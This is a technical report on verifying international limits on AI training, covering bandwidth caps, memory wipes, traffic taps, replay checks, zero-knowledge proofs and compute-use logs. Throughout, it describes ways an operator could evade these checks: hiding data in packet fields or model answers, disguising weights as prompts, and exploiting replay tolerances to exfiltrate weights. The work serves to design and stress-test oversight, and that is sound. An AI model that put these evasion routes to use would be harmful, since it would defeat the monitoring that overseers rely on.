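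Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried basic DiLoCo on their cluster, with an exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected the run because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s. An operator could avoid these bursts by spreading out the transfers, so the result is only weak evidence that a monitor would catch a careful cheater. The 1 MB/s cap would still have helped, since sending 100 gigabytes at that rate takes about a day.

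*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which also makes each exchange smaller. Each group sends only the largest 1 to 3% of its changes, rounded to two bits each, and keeps the rest in a buffer to add to its next update. On a model with 512 million parameters, conventional training exchanged 1.02 gigabytes 2,445 times. SparseLoCo exchanged 17 megabytes 163 times, about 900 times less in total, and the final prediction error was almost the same (2.70 compared with 2.69).

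*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of the method. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. Every 30 steps, they exchanged updates that had been compressed 146-fold. The paper reports 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computation, with uploads limited to about 14 MB/s, close to the looser cap. The compression settings imply updates of about 2 gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to upload at that speed, so the actual connections may have been faster.

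Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, since the data and training recipes also differed.

The table applies the same compression and 30-step interval to a trillion-parameter model, assuming that each step takes ten seconds and training pauses while a rack uploads its update.

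| Cap per rack | Time to send a full update | Time to send a compressed update | Slowdown with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 46 minutes | About 10 times |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 7.6 hours | About 90 times |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 3.2 days | About 900 times |

Exchanging updates every 300 steps would reduce the slowdown at 10 MB/s to about a factor of two, but the model would probably learn less from the same computation. When Sarfi and colleagues lengthened the interval from 15 steps to 50, their best prediction error with eight copies rose from 2.70 to 2.78.

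Nobody has shown publicly how well these methods work at the scale of a frontier run. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventh of the compute for DeepSeek-V3. The number of copies of the model matters even more. A site with 100,000 chips has about 1,400 racks of 72, and if each rack held its own copy, there would be 70 times as many copies as Covenant's participants had. With an exchange every 50 steps, going from 8 copies to 32 raised SparseLoCo's best prediction error from 2.78 to 2.88. Covenant's participants also downloaded one another's updates directly. With 1,400 racks, a cap on network traffic would make that impossible, so a central machine would have to merge the updates first.

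*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulator to extrapolate from the published experiments. The simulator models an operator training on many small, undeclared clusters connected at 12.5 MB/s, slightly above the looser cap. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 34 clusters of 16 chips, about $31 million of hardware and up to two years. At that connection speed, training would cost about three times as much as at a single site. Efficiency falls as the number of copies of the model grows, mainly because the copies diverge, and reaches 15% with 625 clusters.

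These simulated results, for clusters much smaller than a rack, suggest that a 10 MB/s cap would make training several times more expensive but wouldn't prevent it. The stricter caps look much more effective, though developers have commercial reasons to keep improving the methods that weaken them. Google, for example, designed Decoupled DiLoCo to keep a training run going when chips fail. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, splitting the run into 16 independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips.

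### Declared rollouts and undeclared updates

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for traffic limits, because rollouts are text and fit under any cap that lets a model serve customers. An operator could in principle generate rollouts on its declared machines and calculate the updates on undeclared chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning, and they warn that network limits may not work against it. Clymer thinks the verification prototypes available when he wrote would hardly slow training at all.

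To prevent this, inspectors have to limit how much undeclared compute exists, stop new weights from reaching the declared machines, and account for the traffic that leaves them.

Undeclared compute matters because the updates need few chips compared with the rollouts. One training chip can keep up with about 21 generating chips at the chip speeds assumed earlier, if it trains on a sixteenth of the generated tokens. The table shows how much declared compute an operator could use for rollouts before its undeclared chips fell behind.

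| Undeclared share of the operator's compute | Declared compute it could use for rollouts, as a share of the total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% (all of it) |
| 1.5% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Reducing the undeclared share from 5% to 0.1% would therefore shrink the largest such project by a factor of more than 40. These figures would change if developers learned to train on much less than a sixteenth of their rollouts. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, accuracy began to fall at that fraction.

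The undeclared share also determines how strict the network limits need to be. If 5% of an operator's compute is undeclared, slowing training on the declared chips by much more than a factor of 20 achieves little, because the undeclared chips could then do more training than all the declared ones. If the share is 0.1%, slowing training further remains useful up to a factor of about 1,000.

### How much compute might be undeclared

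Clymer's 5% is an assumption based on the past accuracy of military intelligence. He says agencies' estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads have historically had a median error of 15%. He expects chips to be easier to count, but thinks it would still be hard to tell whether the Chinese government had diverted 5% of China's compute.

The 0.1% figure is the optimistic end of a range from the AI Futures Project. The group estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before a deal and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. The upper end of the range is close to the 1.5% of existing chips that the group expects to be unable to trace, according to Astral Codex Ten.

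Clymer's 5% is a share of one developer's or country's compute, while the AI Futures Project's range is a share of the whole world's. If a country owned a tenth of the world's chips, hiding 1% of the global total would mean hiding 10% of its own. The two estimates may therefore be closer than they look, and even if an optimistic global figure is right, a cheating state could have enough hidden chips for its updates.

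Recent smuggling shows how uncertain the starting count of chips is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s reached China through 2025 in breach of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. The Chinese government may know about these chips and could declare them under a treaty, but American inspectors could not fully check the declaration against the manufacturers' sales records.

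Clusters below a treaty's reporting threshold can also add to undeclared compute. In Rahman's simulation, two clusters of 16 H100s, the largest the MIRI draft exempts, could together exceed the draft's 10^24 FLOP limit within two years for about $1.6 million. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which lets a small cluster hold a larger model, so Rahman proposes that states also register clusters with more than a certain amount of memory.

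### New weights coming in

A cap would slow the delivery of new weights to the machines that generate rollouts. Volunteers in the INTELLECT-2 project received each 62-gigabyte file in 14 minutes. The same file would take 1.7 hours at 10 MB/s and about a week at 100 kB/s. Sending only the weights that have changed, as the ROSE system does, would be faster.

It isn't clear how much such delays would matter. Clymer considers splitting a model into parts of about 3 gigabytes, which would each take about eight hours to send at 100 kB/s. He thinks updates every few hours would probably be frequent enough, since rollouts are getting longer. However, the published tests with delayed weights cover lags of only four or five updates.

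Inspectors therefore can't assume that a cap keeps new models out. They could require all weights to come from a store of registered models over a separate fast link, but the ordinary link would still have to accept prompts, documents and images, and an operator could disguise weights as one of these.

### Unexplained traffic going out

If inspectors re-run samples of the declared work, rollouts from an unregistered model shouldn't match the output of the registered one. But small differences between chips make the match imperfect, and Clymer reports that current prototypes leave about 1% of output open to manipulation. At a cap of 100 kB/s, that is 86 megabytes a day from each rack, enough for tens of millions of tokens of text. Reducing that share to 0.01% would leave less than a megabyte a day.

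*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to produce evidence of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, but explicitly excludes undeclared compute. None of these checks would find a mismatch if a registered model generated the text, as in a synthetic-data pipeline.

### Wiping memory

Even a slow connection can deliver a large file if the receiving machine can store the pieces for weeks. Regular memory wipes would delete those pieces, along with any model the operator was secretly training inside the rack. After each wipe, the operator would reload only approved software and weights. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, memory checks are an optional addition to devices that record network traffic.

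The inspector can't trust the operator or the machine's software to confirm that the machine's memory is empty. Instead, the inspector makes the machine fill its memory with data that the inspector can check, leaving no room for anything else. This method is called proof of secure erasure, and Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test of it.

The inspector sends a short random seed, from which the machine calculates a value, or label, for every memory location. The labels come from a hash function H, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable output:

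label of location n = H(n, labels of certain other locations)

The machine must calculate the other labels before it can calculate the label of n. The inspector then asks for the labels at random locations and allows very little time for each reply. A machine that had kept something else in one of these locations would have to rebuild the missing label from other labels. Amodo Design assumed a time limit of one millisecond, during which the processor in its test could calculate about 40,900 hashes. Rebuilding a label took at least 65,536 hashes, so a correct reply within the limit showed that the label was in memory.

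The wipe is slow because this security requires the machine to calculate many intermediate labels that it later discards. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) as a single structure required calculating over 2,000 labels for each one stored, and would have taken 61 hours. Amodo Design divided the memory into sections, each just large enough to stay secure, and filled them in parallel. It estimates that wiping one tray of a GB200, the server design used in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

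Disks take much longer to wipe. Amodo Design filled a one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 MB/s, but the write speed fell sharply after the first 12 gigabytes, and filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. Scaling this up to a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage gives just over 24 hours. Nobody timed a whole rack, which can hold around 500 terabytes. The 24-hour figure is sometimes given as the time needed to wipe a rack, but it would apply only if all the trays could wipe their disks at the same time.

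The wipe also has to cover every device at once, including easily overlooked ones such as network switches, or the operator could move data from one device to another ahead of it. Some memory has to hold the program doing the wiping, although Amodo Design believes a stripped-down operating system could keep this below one gibibyte. Clymer calculates that one gigabyte is about 0.005% of the main memory in a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each. To have a 99% chance of finding an unwiped region that small, an inspector would need to check about 90,000 random locations, which takes about a minute and a half at one millisecond each. One gigabyte is far too little for a frontier model, but it could hold a small set of added weights like those that LoRA trains.

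Amodo Design plans to test writing to several disks in parallel, using the AI chips to calculate labels for the disks, and wiping only part of a system at a time. Keeping the disks outside the racks may be the most promising idea. A rack that only runs approved models has little need for permanent storage, and without that storage the 43-minute estimate would apply.

Combining wipes with a network cap limits how much new data a rack can accumulate.

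| Cap per rack | Wipe every day | Wipe every six hours | Wipe every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 864 GB | 216 GB | 3 GB |
| 1 MB/s | 86 GB | 22 GB | 300 MB |
| 100 kB/s | 8.6 GB | 2.2 GB | 30 MB |

A 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of a rack's time if done daily and 12% if done every six hours. With a daily wipe and a cap of 1 MB/s, a rack could never receive a complete new copy of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. It could still receive a smaller model or a compressed set of changes, so these settings would make reinforcement learning harder but would not rule it out.

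### Which limits would slow training

Clymer proposes three thresholds and thinks that meeting any one of them would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

- Inspectors can account for more than 95% of the computation or memory on declared machines.
- Inspectors wipe memory every few minutes.
- Re-running outputs leaves less than 0.01% of traffic available for hidden messages.

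He estimates that developers would then need at least a year to get around the limits, if they could at all. When he first published this analysis, he knew of no prototype that met any of the thresholds. But in a later note, he wrote that inspectors could probably have such measures ready at short notice, and that accounting for memory and re-running outputs were "probably workable".

The note doesn't single out memory wipes in this way, and Amodo Design's results suggest why they are harder. If a rack is wiped every five minutes, each wipe, including reloading the model, has to finish in 15 seconds to keep the lost time to 5%. The current estimate for a tray without disks is about 170 times longer. Less frequent wipes are still useful alongside a strict cap, but an agreement that relied on wipes alone would need much faster ones.

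Clymer's estimate of a year also assumes that people develop the new algorithms. If AI systems do much of that research, he sees no fundamental reason why limits on communication would keep working. Operators might also train many small models, each inside a single rack, and send out only the experimental results, which could advance AI research without any large exchange of weights.

### What the limits would cost ordinary users

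A cap of 1 MB/s would affect text services little, but images and video need more bandwidth. In tests by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of 700 kB/s, close to the limit. Short video clips caused less traffic overall because they took so long to compute. These tests ran on very few chips. A full rack would produce far more images per second, so the cap would limit how many customers the rack could serve.

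Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen have the opposite problem, because most of their data comes in. If a compressed screenshot is half a megabyte and an agent needs one every ten seconds, a rack could support 200 agents at 10 MB/s, 20 at 1 MB/s and 2 at 100 kB/s. The strictest cap, which Clymer based on agents that need only text, would rule out most of this screen-based work. Robots that send continuous video would need more bandwidth still.

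Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend adjusting the limit to each cluster's work. Operators could keep most racks on a tight cap for text and reserve a few with looser caps for images and video. Separate limits for incoming and outgoing traffic would also help, since an agent that receives screenshots usually sends back only short commands. But a rack allowed 10 MB/s for incoming screenshots could also receive new weights a hundred times faster than one capped at 100 kB/s, so inspectors would have to wipe it more often or check much more of its work.

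## Recording traffic and re-running a sample

A bandwidth cap limits how much data leaves a rack, whatever the data is. To check whether outgoing text came from an approved model, inspectors can record the traffic, later pick a random sample, and have the declared model run again on the same input. If the operator's account is true, the second run should reproduce the recorded output.

### From a tapped cable to a checked answer

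*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes the procedure for two rival states that don't trust each other's chips. Inspectors fit network taps to the operator's cables. Each tap computes a hash of the passing data and sends only the hash to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data. A hash is a short string of digits that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the data changes. It serves as a commitment, because the operator can't later find different data that gives the same hash. The inspectors can't work back from the hash to the prompts and answers.

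Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The operator must bring the data behind them into a sealed evaluation environment, a set of computers with no outside connection. These computers check that the data produces the committed hash, run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output. Only a short finding leaves the environment, in a format both sides agreed on in advance.

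The operator commits to its records before it knows which ones the inspector will pick, so it can't record only those honestly. The overview assumes an operator that cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Such an operator has to escape detection in every check, because the inspector needs to catch it only once.

The taps are kept simple to leave little for an attacker to exploit. They don't interpret what they record, so a hash may begin in the middle of a file. The operator can supply an index that links ranges of hashes to particular prompts and answers. The inspector doesn't have to trust this index, since a false entry would point to data that fails the check.

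A mismatch can occur without cheating, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory or the checking software can have faults. Treating every such fault as a violation would soon collapse the agreement. But the checks would deter nobody if operators could always blame a malfunction. The overview therefore proposes that both sides catalogue typical false alarms before deployment. They would also agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures, continuing until each mismatch is attributed to error or malice.

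### A tap for a whole site

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to tap all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Hashing this traffic isn't enough, because an operator could hide messages in details that no replay can check. For example, the sender of a packet can often choose its port number freely and use it to encode information.

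The device overwrites such fields with random numbers. Neither side may control these numbers, so each side commits to its own number, both reveal them, and the device combines the two. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information their timing could carry. It hashes their contents and sends the hashes to the inspector. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator can then confirm that only hashes are leaving, without trusting the inspector's processors.

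Hashes can still reveal secrets if each one covers too little text. A model may have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the inspector could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip, working as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining, could try every plausible sequence of up to about seven tokens in a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

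Storage looks affordable even under pessimistic assumptions. Cankaya and colleagues considered a site with 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, with each token sent in its own 200-byte packet. The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of what such a site costs. Sending several tokens per packet and compressing the records could reduce the volume by orders of magnitude.

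Nobody has built this device. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Existing hardware performs the individual steps at such speeds, and the team expects a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers. Physical taps do exist as prototypes, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention one by Ulyssean from 2025 and one by Amodo from 2026.

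A tap at the edge of the site can't detect a hidden training run until some of the run's results leave the site. Detecting the run earlier would require other checks, such as taps between racks. The edge tap also doesn't prevent an operator from hiding data, such as new weights, in incoming prompts and images.

### How many records to check

Suppose a share q of the operator's records is false and the inspector checks m of them, chosen at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − q of landing on a true record, so the probability that all m do is (1 − q)^m. Therefore:

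probability of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − q)^m

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives a worked example. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. With 32,000 checks, the inspector has the same chance of catching an operator that falsifies only 0.01%. The total number of records makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a large site needs about as many checks as a small one.

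Each check also takes little compute. Cankaya assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters and an average of 6,000 tokens per record, based on requests to a service that passes customers' prompts to many models. Re-running 3,200 records then takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could do this in 11 hours at the 10% of peak speed assumed earlier for generation.

Daily checks would leave very little room for cheating. The site with 100,000 chips would generate about 6.3 × 10^15 tokens in a year. If the inspector checks 3,200 records every day and the operator accepts at most a 10% chance of discovery over the year, the operator can falsify only about one record in 11 million. If all records are the same length, that is about 570 million tokens a year, less than a quarter of what Gill and colleagues' small customer-service agent processed while generating its rollouts. Sampling equal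 stretches of traffic instead of whole conversations would prevent the operator from hiding its false text in a few very long records.

This calculation assumes that a false record always fails when an inspector checks it. Ordinary rounding errors make this harder to ensure.

### Why identical runs can give different numbers

Chips round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

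An AI chip adds up thousands of numbers for a single intermediate result, and adding them in a different order can change the result slightly because of rounding. The order depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests that the chip processes together. *Sable* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of exact inference, points out that if a tiny difference changes the choice of one token, every later token can change too. An honest operator could therefore fail a check that simply compares the recorded answer with the re-run one.

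Inspectors could tolerate small differences between the recorded output and the re-run. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied an attacker who controls a server and smuggles out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. Their check re-runs the model with the same random numbers and allows for rounding differences. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, it cut the information an attacker could hide to under 0.5% of the theoretical maximum.

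Even this small allowance adds up at a large site. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the remaining 0.5% is about 0.1 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits for an unchecked token. In the worst case, with hidden data in every answer, the site with 100,000 chips could send out the equivalent of roughly 100 billion tokens a day without failing a check. Exact checking would allow only 570 million tokens a year. Checking more records wouldn't close this gap, so making each check more exact matters far more than adding checks.

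Developers can also use software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, did this with a loss of about 20% in throughput. In April 2026, DeepSeek reported minimal overhead for similar software in its V4 model.

### Recording the conditions of a run

In June 2026, Cankaya of MIRI showed that inspectors can often reproduce results exactly without changing the inference software. The differences between runs usually aren't random, even though they look it. With two widely used inference programs on Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched to the last bit when conditions stayed the same, even on different chips of the same type. The text of other requests in the batch never affected the result, but the number of requests often did.

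For an exact replay, the operator has to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how it split the model across chips
- the versions of all software
- the batch size at each forward pass

Only the last of these normally changes while a service is running, and it adds one whole number to the log for each pass. Some systems mix prompt reading and token generation in one pass, and their operators must also record the length and stage of each request.

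Replay also needs the random numbers used to pick each token. If the operator could choose them freely, it could steer the model towards any plausible answer, so Sable specifies a seed that the server didn't choose.

Cankaya found true randomness only in a few programs that convert weights stored as small whole numbers. These programs add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Switching to another program for the same job removed the randomness for one model.

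Inspectors may not need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote software that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. For one of the two main building blocks of a small language model, it exactly reproduced every intermediate result from all four types. For the other, it matched all 71 million values in a test with 4,000 tokens. The software is slow, but inspectors would run it only on a random sample. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 checks a day would need the raw computing power of about three server processors, or at least ten times as many counting the work of imitating the rounding.

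Rounding errors can also help inspectors, because they depend on the hardware and software that produced them. If an operator secretly added requests to a batch, a re-run at the declared batch size might not reproduce the output. This check doesn't always work, because batch size stopped affecting the results when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

The imitation software doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most leading models are MoE models. Repeated runs of several of them on real chips did match exactly. All the tests ran inference on Nvidia chips. Training software uses more operations whose order can vary, so replaying training exactly might require developers to choose different programs for those operations.

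### Whose hardware runs the check

Running the check on the inspector's own hardware gives the clearest result, because the inspector knows which weights and code the machine is using and can compare them with the register. But it also puts the operator's weights and its customers' conversations on a rival's computers. The system overview proposes sealing these computers and repeating each computation on machines from several makers. Small, simple devices would control what comes out, so that nobody has to trust the large, complicated machines that do the re-running.

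If the operator supplies the hardware, the operator's secrets are safer, but the inspector learns less because the machine might be running any program that produces the right output. The inspector can confirm that the output matches the commitment and measure how much data went in and how long the work took, but can't tell whether the program was an approved model.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this choice. It convinces the inspector that a committed model gives the recorded output, and reveals nothing else.

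| | Inspector's hardware | Operator's hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a match shows | The registered model gives the recorded output | Some program gives the recorded output | The committed model gives the recorded output |
| What the operator risks revealing | Weights, code and customers' data, if the sealing fails | The size and timing of tasks | Nothing beyond the statement itself |
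| Computing cost per sampled record | About one extra run, or more with imitation software | About one extra run | Tens to thousands of times the original run |

### Checking the size of each task

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) aims to give inspectors something they can check without learning the operator's secrets. It proposes a property, compartmentalization, that inference naturally has and frontier training can't have. A site's work is compartmentalized if it splits into separate tasks that all start from the same frozen weights and code, each with limited input, output and computation. An inspector can then pick a task and check that a machine starting from that frozen state, and receiving only the recorded input, can produce the recorded output within the limits.

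A long conversation easily fits in a single task. A million tokens of text take up about 4 megabytes, and a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to process them, not counting the computation used to compare tokens with one another. A training run of 10^24 FLOP needs five million times as much computation, so it can't be a single task.

Splitting the run into many small tasks doesn't help either, because each training step depends on the weights and optimizer averages from the previous step. For a model with a trillion parameters, these take up about 10 terabytes, at ten bytes per parameter. Each small task would need all of that as input, which is 2.5 million times the size of the conversation. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed for the purpose.

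The margin is much smaller for minor changes to an existing model. A 100-megabyte set of added weights is only 25 times the size of the long conversation, and limits high enough to allow video might let it through.

Whether a rollout passes depends largely on what the operator may freeze. If the frozen state is an approved model, a rollout from updated weights needs the update as part of its input, which could exceed the limit. But if the operator may declare a new frozen state after every update, each rollout is a small task and passes. Inspectors would have to compare the frozen state with the register or restrict how often it can change.

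### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

The operator's software makes such a proof by turning the run into a long list of equations and proving that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The cryptography for each elementary step takes far longer than the step itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more. One earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove a single inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best methods as thousands of times slower than plain inference.

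The overhead has fallen quickly since then. FlashProve, which Anthropic published in November 2026, has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Other recent systems prove a whole generated answer at once instead of proving the growing text again for every new token (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

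Proving every answer with an overhead of 95 times would take far too much computing, but an inspector needs proofs only for a sample. If the figure refers to chip time, proving one answer in 10,000 adds just under 1% to the operator's computing. Proving the 3,200 daily records in Cankaya's example would occupy about 43 H100s all day, a tiny part of a site with 100,000 chips. This overhead no longer looks like a serious objection to using proofs in a treaty. Cankaya, who also wrote the system overview, has since called the current version outdated, partly because it underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs would become practical. These proofs could make the sealed evaluation environment unnecessary.

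Companies also have their own reasons to develop these proofs. Customers want to know they are getting the model they pay for, and developers want to detect tampering by insiders. According to a summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, held in May, proving which version of a model is running is commercially useful and achievable with current methods. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

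Proofs can be faster if the operator is willing to reveal some of the values inside the model. In the method of Anchuri and colleagues, the operator commits to every intermediate value in a run. The inspector then traces a random path back from the output to the input, checking that each value on the path follows from those that feed into it. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the method is designed mainly to detect a model that behaves very differently from the declared one.

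### What a proof leaves open

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a run into pieces and proves a random selection of them. It distinguishes two ways this can fail. The cryptography might let someone prove a false statement, or the equations behind the proof might not describe the intended model correctly, in which case even a valid proof would reveal little about the model.

Even a correct proof doesn't show which chip did the work. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving the answers of commercial services, claims only to prove that the company has a valid record of the computation. That is enough for a paying customer, because producing the record later takes at least as much work as running the model honestly. An inspector also wants to know what the declared chips were doing all day. An operator that sends the same stored answer to a thousand customers will pass a thousand checks,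 although its chips computed the answer only once.

Inspectors therefore have to compare the proven work with what the chips could have done. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests re-running a sample of the recorded requests to estimate how much chip time all of them need, then comparing that total with the site's capacity. Inspectors would have to count repeated answers only once. Re-running the sample would then provide evidence that the declared work produced the recorded text, which a power meter can't provide.

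Operators can also use cryptography to prove that they carried out training steps as declared, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes several systems for doing this. If a treaty allowed limited training, operators might use these systems to show that a permitted run followed its declared plan.

### Rollouts, synthetic data and the approved model

Once a reinforcement-learning run has moved the weights far enough from the registered ones, the registered model won't reproduce the run's rollouts, and checking a small sample of records will probably reveal the mismatch. If 1% of a site's records were rollouts that failed replay, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

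Experiments support this, at least for clear differences between models. *TOPLOC*, a method that compares compact fingerprints of a model's intermediate results, detected every change of model, prompt or number format in its developers' tests and raised no false alarms. It also worked across different types of chip.

A model that has had only a few updates is harder to detect. Each update may leave most weights unchanged, as in the ROSE system, so the updated model would often choose the same tokens as the approved one. A check that allows for rounding differences might let some of its rollouts through. Exact replay is much stricter, especially if the operator must also commit to a hash of the model's final internal state, which would almost certainly change with the weights.

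Rollouts fail a replay check only because the inspector doesn't have the weights that produced them. In the INTELLECT-2 project, Jaghouar and colleagues could check their volunteers' rollouts because they had every version of the model. A treaty that allowed some reinforcement learning could require operators to register each version of the model, and inspectors could then use replay to confirm and count the rollouts.

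| Work on declared chips | Result of replay against the approved model |
|---|---|
| Answering customers with the approved model | Passes |
| Generating synthetic data with the approved model | Passes |
| Scoring another model's attempts with the approved model | Passes |
| First batch of rollouts in a run that starts from the approved model | Passes |
| Rollouts after the weights have changed | Fails exact replay; a tolerant check may miss small changes |

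The first four rows pass because the operator's declaration is true. When an approved model generates 5 trillion tokens for a training set, every token follows from the recorded prompt and the registered weights. The share of false records, q, is zero, so the inspector cannot find one, however many records they check. More exact replay, or proofs that need less compute, would only confirm that the approved model generated the text.

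The system overview also aims to detect approved models being used for forbidden tasks. The evaluation environment has access to the prompts, so its software could screen them as well as re-run them. Screening might expose a request for help with fraud, because the purpose is visible in the text. But a request made to generate training data can be identical to a customer's, and an inspector could tell them apart only by finding out where the answer went.

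## Auditing logs to trace what outputs are used for

An inspector can't tell from a chip whether an approved model is answering a customer or writing training data. That depends on who receives the text, where they store it and whether a training job later reads it. The operator holds most of the records that would show this.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a verification system for rival states, argues that inspectors need a record of each workload because aggregate figures, such as the split between training and inference, reveal too little. A company could truthfully report that 90% of its compute went to inference even if half of that inference produced reinforcement-learning rollouts.

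### What a company would log

The most detailed plan for such records is Dean and Larsen's, published in November 2026. They wrote it for AI companies, but an inspectorate would need much the same information. Each company would keep a database with an entry for every workload, recording the chip type, time window and chip-hours. The other details recorded would depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Who ran it | What else the log contains |
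|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; links to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents the job started |
| Inference for customers | Customer's account or key | Model, number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and the transcript if the company may keep it |
| Inference inside the company | Internal key | The same details, with links to any AI research jobs it launched |
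| Monitoring for misuse | Owner | Model, number of tokens, a link to the monitored workload, and the transcript if the company may keep the input |

The links matter because agents now start many jobs themselves. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to improve a model's mathematics, and the agent starts a job that writes 100,000 problems. A training job later lists the file of problems among its datasets. The links let an auditor trace that file from the training job back to the agent's session, which would otherwise look like ordinary programming.

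The log entry recording whether an output is used for training is the most useful one here, and probably the hardest to keep accurate, because a company can decide to train on a conversation months later. The company would then need to add a dated correction to the log and leave the original entry in place. It would also need to correct any published figures that had counted the conversation as ordinary customer service.

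### From the log to published shares

The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly enough to include projects that improve both safety and capabilities. The company also estimates idle compute, which includes spare chips on standby, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

They give one example of what the result might look like and another in which the company has moved compute away from capabilities work.

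| Use of compute | First example | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer requests later trained on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer requests | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The examples don't list internal inference (rollouts, evaluations and the company's own coding agents) separately, so the 64% presumably includes any rollouts that serve capabilities work. Auditors would have to use the log to find how many chip-hours went into rollouts, because the published figures alone wouldn't show it.

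Each disclosure would also include the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute outside that category really went to capabilities work, 30 picks would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work from the company's own description.

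Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with real penalties. They expect companies would then do a lot of internal checking, since chief executives and boards would want to be sure the reports weren't false.

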